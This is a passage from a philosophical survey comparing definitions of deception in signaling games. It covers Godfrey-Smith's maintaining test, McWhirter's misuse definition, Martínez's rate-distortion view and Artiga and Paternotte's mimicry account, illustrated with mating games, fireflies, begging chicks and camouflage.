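Suppose that amphibious females in System 1.2 send M1 more and more often, until they always send it. The male's posterior after M1 moves from (7/9, 2/9, 0) to (7/16, 9/16, 0). The beach is still worth 8 to him, compared with 5.6 for the water and 4.4 for dry land, so he keeps going there, and this use of M1 counts as maintaining. If amphibious females instead send M2 more often, his posterior for S2 after M2 rises above 4/5 once they send it more than 8/9 of the time. He then takes them to the water, where he would also have gone without a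 signal. The table gives the results for all four uses of M1 and M2.

| Use in System 1.2 | Male's response if it becomes more common | Verdict of the test | Effect on his accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 in S1 | dry land, above 8/9 | deceptive | informs |
| M1 in S2 | beach throughout | not deceptive | misleads |
| M2 in S1 | beach throughout | not deceptive | misleads |
| M2 in S2 | water, above 8/9 | deceptive | informs |

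The test's result is the opposite of the accuracy view's in every row. The females' high payoffs in System 1.2 depend on keeping the male unsure of their type, and the uses that inform him are the ones that threaten those payoffs.

Fallis and Lewis conclude from M1 in S2 that a deceptive use need not be non-maintaining. This assumes that misleading the receiver in a way that benefits the sender is enough for deception, which Godfrey-Smith could deny. They conclude from M2 in S2 that a non-maintaining use need not be deceptive. Their stated reason is that M2 doesn't mislead, which begs the question against a definition designed not to require misleading. But the example doesn't need that premise, because M2 brings the male closer to the truth about every state, and few people would call it the deceptive signal of the two, whatever they think deception requires.

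A better reply for Godfrey-Smith is that the formal test doesn't capture his idea. The test covers only the receiver's response to M, whereas he wrote about the whole arrangement. If amphibious females send M1 more than 17/18 of the time, M2 comes almost entirely from terrestrial females, so the male starts taking its senders to dry land, where they get 2 instead of 10. M1 in S2 would therefore undermine System 1.2, though not through the male's response to M1. This answers the objection based on M1 but not the one based on M2.

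The test also fails on the firefly once every predator flashes, because the probability that a predator flashes can't rise any further. One could instead make predators more common, until males did better to ignore flashes, but the same kind of change would make M1 deceptive in System 1.1. If amphibious females were more than four times as common as terrestrial ones, a male who received M1 would go to the water instead of the beach.

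A version closer to Godfrey-Smith's examples would depend on whether the receiver benefits from its response on the occasions in question. A monkey that flees from a non-existent predator gains nothing, and a male firefly that approaches a predator may die. In Systems 1.1 and 1.2, a male who takes an amphibious female to the beach gets 8, which is more than the 6.7 he would average without signals, so these meetings help to sustain his response. In System 3.2, he gets 0 from taking an amphibious female to dry land, and he would average 4.7 without signals. M1 is therefore deceptive in System 3.2 but not in Systems 1.1 and 1.2. This version matches Godfrey-Smith's verdicts on the firefly and System 1.1, and Fallis and Lewis's verdict on System 3.2. It would differ from Fallis and Lewis's verdict on System 1.2, but their case for deception is weaker there anyway, because an amphibious female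 would do equally well by sending M2.

The drawback is that deception could never help the receiver. Birch draws a similar distinction between two uses of a signal, but bases it on why receivers came to respond as they do, not on the signal's present effects. He can therefore count the pied babblers' purr call as deceptive even when following it saves fledglings from a predator, since they follow it only because it has meant food in the past.

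Martínez had stated Godfrey-Smith's test differently in 2015. As Fallis and Lewis report it, a use of M in S is non-maintaining if the receiver would stop distinguishing between signals, and do the same thing after every one, once the sender always sent M in S. By this standard, neither M1 nor M2 is deceptive when an amphibious female sends it in System 1.2, because the male would still distinguish between signals if these females always sent M1 or always sent M2. If they always sent M1, he would go to the beach after M1, to dry land after M2 and to the water after M3. If they always sent M2, he would go to dry land after M1 and to the water after M2 or M3.

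Fallis and Lewis object to this version because of one of Martínez's own examples, in which the sender already uses M1 in every state except S2. If she always uses it in S2 as well, the receiver always does the same thing, but only because he never gets any other signal. He would still respond differently to another signal, so he hasn't stopped paying attention to her signals.

### Departures from the average use

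A guilty person who says "I am innocent" relies on the fact that most people who say it are telling the truth. McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, defines deception by comparing an individual sender with the population they belong to. The receiver knows how senders use the signal on average, but not how this sender uses it.

Let G be the individual sender. As Fallis and Lewis state McWhirter's definition, G misuses M in state S if

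P(S | M from G) > P(S | M from the population)

and, for at least one false state S′,

P(S′ | M from the population) > P(S′ | M from G)

So a receiver who relies on the population's average gives less probability to the true state, and more to some false state, than a receiver who knew G's rule would. The condition on S′ is redundant, since probabilities sum to one. Misuse becomes deception when G also benefits and the receiver loses, by Skyrms's standards.

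McWhirter applies the definition to begging chicks. Suppose that chicks are hungry half the time, that hungry ones always beg, and that well-fed ones beg a fifth of the time. Begging then raises a parent's probability that a chick is hungry from 1/2 to 5/6. One greedy chick always begs, so its begging carries no information, and a parent who knew this would stay at 1/2. When this chick begs while well fed, the parent's probability for the true state is 1/6 instead of 1/2, so the chick is misusing the signal. In this case the parent is also misled under the accuracy view.

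The parent is calibrated to the population but not to the greedy chick, so this chick's begging can mislead the parent on average. The begging improves the parent's accuracy by 0.74 bits when the chick is hungry and reduces it by 1.58 bits when it isn't, an average loss of 0.42 bits.

If every female in System 1.2 randomizes in the same way, none departs from the average, so M1 isn't deceptive on McWhirter's definition. Fallis and Lewis take this as proof that deception doesn't require misuse, again relying on their own judgment that M1 is deceptive.

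The verdict under McWhirter's definition changes if each female inherits a fixed rule and the fractions 7/9 and 2/9 come only from the mix of rules in the population. One such rule is to send M1 whether terrestrial or amphibious. A male who knew that a female followed this rule would give S2 a probability of 1/2 after M1, instead of 2/9, so she misuses M1 when she is amphibious. Males still face the same odds as in a population where everyone randomizes, so the two populations are equivalent on the accuracy view, but only the one with fixed rules contains deception under McWhirter's definition.

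In Fallis and Lewis's other counterexample, a rogue informs the receiver. When members of the population send M1, the receiver's probabilities for S1, S2 and S3 go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). The rogue always sends M1 in S1 and S2 and never in S3, so a receiver who knew her rule would go to (1/2, 1/2, 0). When she sends M1 in S1, she is misusing it, because the actual receiver gives the true state a probability of 2/5 and one who knew her rule would give it 1/2. But the receiver's probability for S1 has risen from 1/3 to 2/5, and this change is a gain in accuracy on all the measures that Fallis and Lewis consider. They say it would be a stretch to call her signal deceptive even if she benefited.

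The example shows that misuse and loss of accuracy can come apart, but McWhirter already accepts that. His condition on the true state can itself be written as a logarithmic accuracy loss with a different baseline:

log2 [P(S | M from G) / P(S | M from the population)] > 0

The baseline here is what the receiver would have thought if he had known who was signaling, not what he thought before the signal arrived. The rogue's M1 leaves him 0.32 bits worse off by this standard, though 0.26 bits better off measured from his prior. Fallis and Lewis's objection works only for someone who already accepts the prior as the right baseline.

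A different counterexample avoids this assumption. Suppose again that females in System 1.2 inherit fixed rules, and that one female's rule always reveals her type, because she sends M1 if she is terrestrial, M2 if amphibious and M3 if aquatic. When she is amphibious and sends M2, the male gives S2 a probability of 7/9, but he would have been certain of S2 if he had known her rule. She is therefore misusing M2. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. She satisfies every part of McWhirter's definition, even though she differs from the average female only in signalling more reliably.

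This problem arises whenever G's use of a signal would produce a different posterior from the population's. At least one state is then more probable when the signal comes from G, and she misuses the signal each time she sends it in that state, whether she is more or less honest than average. Birch similarly objects that misuse includes cases in which a sender has found a way to convey more information than others can. He thinks the requirement that the receiver be harmed keeps such cases from counting as deception, but in System 1.2 it doesn't, because McWhirter, like Skyrms, measures harm against full knowledge.

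Under McWhirter's definition, whether a signal is deceptive depends on what counts as a kind of sender. If firefly predators are a kind of sender, a flash from one makes a predator's presence certain, whereas a flash from the population at large gives it a probability of 1/3 in Davis's forest. The predator's flash is then deceptive, as most biologists would say. But if amphibious females are also a kind of sender, M1 from one of them makes S2 certain instead of giving it a probability of 1/2, and M1 becomes deceptive in System 1.1. The definition needs a way of grouping senders that separates these cases.

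### Sender and receiver as a single channel

Fallis and Lewis, like Skyrms, assess whether each signal misleads. Martínez argues that the individual signal is the wrong unit to assess. An engineer designing a communication channel chooses an encoder, which turns messages into signals, and a decoder, which turns signals back into messages. In a signaling game, the sender's rule is the encoder and the receiver's rule is the decoder. Together they form a code, which gives the probability of each act in each state. Both players care about the code because it determines their payoffs, and individual signals are only a means of producing it.

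Few codes preserve everything about the state, and a code that discards information can still serve its users well. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon founded, relates the amount of information a code carries to the errors its users must put up with. The rate of a code is the average number of bits that the act carries about the state:

I(S; A) = the average of log2 [P(act | state) / P(act)]

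Distortion is again how far an act's payoff falls below the highest payoff, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rate-distortion function R(D) gives the lowest rate at which some code keeps the average distortion at or below a given level D.

Martínez illustrates this with a game that has three equally common states and one right act for each. Both players get 1 if the receiver chooses the right act and 0 otherwise. They need log2 3, or 1.58, bits to get it right every time. If they don't communicate, the receiver can only guess, and the average distortion is 2/3. Between these extremes, they can use fewer bits by accepting more distortion. For example, a code that is right two thirds of the time needs only 0.33 bits.

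When the players' interests diverge, each has their own measure of distortion. In Game 1, no code brings both to zero, so Martínez looks for codes that can't be improved for one player without making them worse for the other. The table gives three of these codes, with the female's and male's distortions averaged over the three types.

| Code | S1 | S2 | S3 | Female's distortion | Male's distortion | Rate in bits |
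|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the sender | beach | beach | water | 0 | 0.133 | 0.92 |
| Center | beach 0.7, dry land 0.3 | water 0.7, beach 0.3 | water | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.74 |
| Best for the receiver | dry land | water | water | 0.533 | 0 | 0.92 |

System 1.1 produces the code that is best for the sender. This code carries 0.92 bits, which is at least as much as the code that is best for the receiver needs. The male therefore gets enough information, but the code preserves a distinction that matters more to the females than to him.

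The center code lies halfway between the players' favourite codes, and Martínez considers it a plausible choice for a team that wanted to be fair to both. He produces it with three signals. The male goes to dry land after M1, to the water after M2 and to the beach after M3. Terrestrial females send M3 with probability 0.7 and M1 with probability 0.3. Amphibious females send M2 with probability 0.7 and M3 with probability 0.3, and aquatic females always send M2.

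After the male receives M3, his probabilities are (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the female is amphibious, his probability for the true state has fallen from 1/3 to 0.3, and she gets 10 at the beach instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type. M3 is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition. Martínez finds it awkward to say that the female is manipulating the male when the result is as fair as possible to both.

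In this example, as Martínez notes, M3 reduces the male's accuracy on all three of the usual rules. The loss is 0.313 on the Brier rule, 0.183 on the spherical rule and 0.15 bits on the logarithmic rule. M3 also meets Fallis and Lewis's condition on the sender. An amphibious female gets 10 from M3 but averages 4.4 across both her signals, so selection would make M3 more common. Under Fallis and Lewis's definition, the code therefore involves deception, even though a fair-minded designer might have chosen it.

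It isn't clear that this counts against them. Martínez says he disputes only the description of such cases as manipulation, not Skyrms's definition of deception. Skyrms does say that the sender in System 1.1 always manipulates the receiver, but Fallis and Lewis make a weaker claim. They don't require a deceptive signal to harm the receiver, so they can accept that M3 belongs to a fair bargain and still call it deceptive.

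The same code can arise in more than one way, which is another reason to examine the signals as well as the code. Martínez points out that any code can be produced by a sender who reveals the state completely and a receiver who then chooses each act with the right probability. For the center code, each female would announce her type. The male would then take terrestrial females to the beach 7 times out of 10 and amphibious ones 3 times out of 10, knowing in each case that he could do better elsewhere. Everyone's payoffs are the same as before, but no signal misleads him. He gives something up knowingly, whereas in the original version he goes to the beach partly because an amphibious female has made him think that she is probably terrestrial. A theory of deception should be able to distinguish these cases, which is impossible from the code alone.

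Systems 1.1 and 1.2 also produce the same code, because the male takes each type of female to the same place in both. Rate-distortion analysis therefore cannot assess M1 in System 1.2 separately. The signals in that system carry 1.08 bits, but the male's acts preserve only 0.92 bits, and the lost information includes the part that misleads him about an amphibious female.

Martínez is right that a signal means nothing in isolation. Fallis and Lewis agree, since the sender's full strategy determines the posterior, but they leave out the receiver's side of the code. Martínez argues that if the female manipulates the male in System 1.1, then he manipulates her in the code that is best for him, where he refuses to go to the beach at all. This code is also an equilibrium. The accuracy view has no counterpart to his manipulating her, since she already knows her type and nothing he does can mislead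 her about it.

*Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, an essay on LessWrong, takes up this argument with the example of a public health agency that advises people not to buy masks, to save a limited supply for doctors. If the agency and the public merely form a channel between states and acts, the only question is whether the resulting acts are good. The essay accepts that senders have their own interests in what to communicate, but it still defends calling a single signal deceptive, because describing the world in a way that helps people decide differs from describing it in a way that controls what they decide. The accuracy test would not count M1 in System 1.1 as deceptive, because M1 informs the male even though it serves to control his choice.

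### Deception as a kind of mimicry

Artiga and Paternotte treat deception as a kind of mimicry, reversing biologists' usual classification. On their account, a mimic's trait partly copies something else, the model, and has the function of putting the receiver in the same representational state as the model would. A representational state is any internal state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, and it doesn't require concepts or beliefs. Mimicry is deceptive when its function is to cause such a state with false content.

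The tail of the spider-tailed viper looks enough like a spider to lure birds, and it has this shape because birds fall for it. The model being imitated need not be a particular thing, or even exist. One moth caterpillar resembles a snake, but no particular species of snake. A liar likewise copies what an honest speaker would say, even if nobody has ever said that sentence. A lie gets its function from the speaker's intention and the viper's tail from natural selection, so the same definition can cover both.

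Function also rules out accidental effects on the receiver, as the sender's benefit does for Fallis and Lewis. In an earlier account, from 2018, Artiga and Paternotte had defined a deceptive state as one with the function of causing a "misinformative state", without saying what misinformative meant. A trait can have this function whoever gains by it, so the appeal to function handles altruistic deception better than a requirement that the sender benefit.

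Birch objected to Skyrms's definition of "misinformative" because it would count a sender as deceptive just for having too few signals. Defining the word as "less accurate" would avoid this, at least when the states start out equally probable, but then the firefly that preys on calibrated males wouldn't count as deceptive either. Artiga and Paternotte say that a misinformative state is one with false content, and they conclude, against Skyrms, that a definition of deception should depend on false content.

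The accuracy view and Artiga and Paternotte's view treat camouflage differently. Suppose one patch of bark in ten has a moth on it, and a calibrated bird notices half of the moths it looks at. When the bird sees only bark, the probability it gives to a moth being there falls from 0.1 to 0.053, so an unnoticed moth reduces its accuracy by 0.93 bits. If moths evolve such good camouflage that no bird notices them, seeing only bark leaves the probability at 0.1 and doesn't mislead the bird. The accuracy view therefore implies that imperfect camouflage is deceptive but perfect camouflage isn't. For Artiga and Paternotte, whether camouflage is deceptive depends on whether it causes or sustains a false state in the bird, such as one representing that there is no prey. If the bird has no such state and just fails to notice the moth, they don't count it as deceived, because they don't think hiding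 the truth is enough for deception.

Under the two approaches, a mimic is also most clearly deceptive at different stages of its history. A predatory firefly's flash reduces males' accuracy most when the mimicry is new, but selection hasn't yet had time to favor the flash for fooling them, so it doesn't have that function. By the time it clearly does, males may have adjusted enough that the flash no longer reduces their accuracy.

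Artiga and Paternotte don't discuss System 1.2, and whether M1 is deceptive there under their definition would depend on what it makes the male represent. He goes to the beach, which suits both terrestrial and amphibious females, so on many theories he would represent the female as "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true. Even if he represented her as "terrestrial", M1 would be deceptive only if its function were to cause this error, and selection in System 1.2 doesn't favor M1 over M2 among amphibious females. M1 in System 3.2 fits their definition better. The male responds by going to dry land, which is right only for a terrestrial female, and his response is making M1 more common among amphibious females.

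Artiga and Paternotte also object to game-theoretic definitions in general. They think deception consists in the receiver misrepresenting the world. The players in a signaling game have payoffs and strategies, but nothing in the model requires them to represent anything, so a definition that uses only what is in the model can't include misrepresentation. They add that many deceptive traits, such as a stick insect's shape, aren't signals. A signal can also deceive by being true, as in a double bluff, when someone truthfully tells a person who distrusts her that a road is dangerous so that he will think it safe.

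The double bluff counts against definitions that require the signal itself to be false, but not against the accuracy view. If the road is dangerous and the warning lowers the hearer's probability of danger, it misleads him, whatever the words mean. The point about stick insects isn't decisive either, as Artiga and Paternotte acknowledge. The accuracy test requires only a change in probabilities, so it could apply to an insect's shape as easily as to a call. The objection that deception consists in misrepresentation is more fundamental. But it works only if an inaccurate probability distribution isn't already a misrepresentation of the world, and Fallis and Lewis would say that it is.

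Critics of the accuracy view also beg the question if they simply insist that mimicry is deceptive. Birch supports the claim by arguing that a technical term in biology should guide research, and that ordinary intuitions about deception matter little. Biologists treat the predatory firefly as a core example of deception, so a definition that excludes it fits their work badly. Birch also doubts that biologists in the field could use a scoring rule to assess a receiver's probabilities. His argument gives Fallis and Lewis a reason to change their definition even if they still think that deception in the ordinary sense requires misleading the receiver. But the argument applies only to biology, and they also wanted a definition that applies to people.

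Artiga and Paternotte's account may eventually have to address accuracy too. They admit in a footnote that perhaps a deceptive trait need only raise the probability of a false representational state. But an onlooker who sees that the third cup is empty also becomes more confident that the ball is under the first, and she may be wrong. To avoid counting this as a step towards deception, they would need to say which increases in confidence matter, and a scoring rule is one way to do that.
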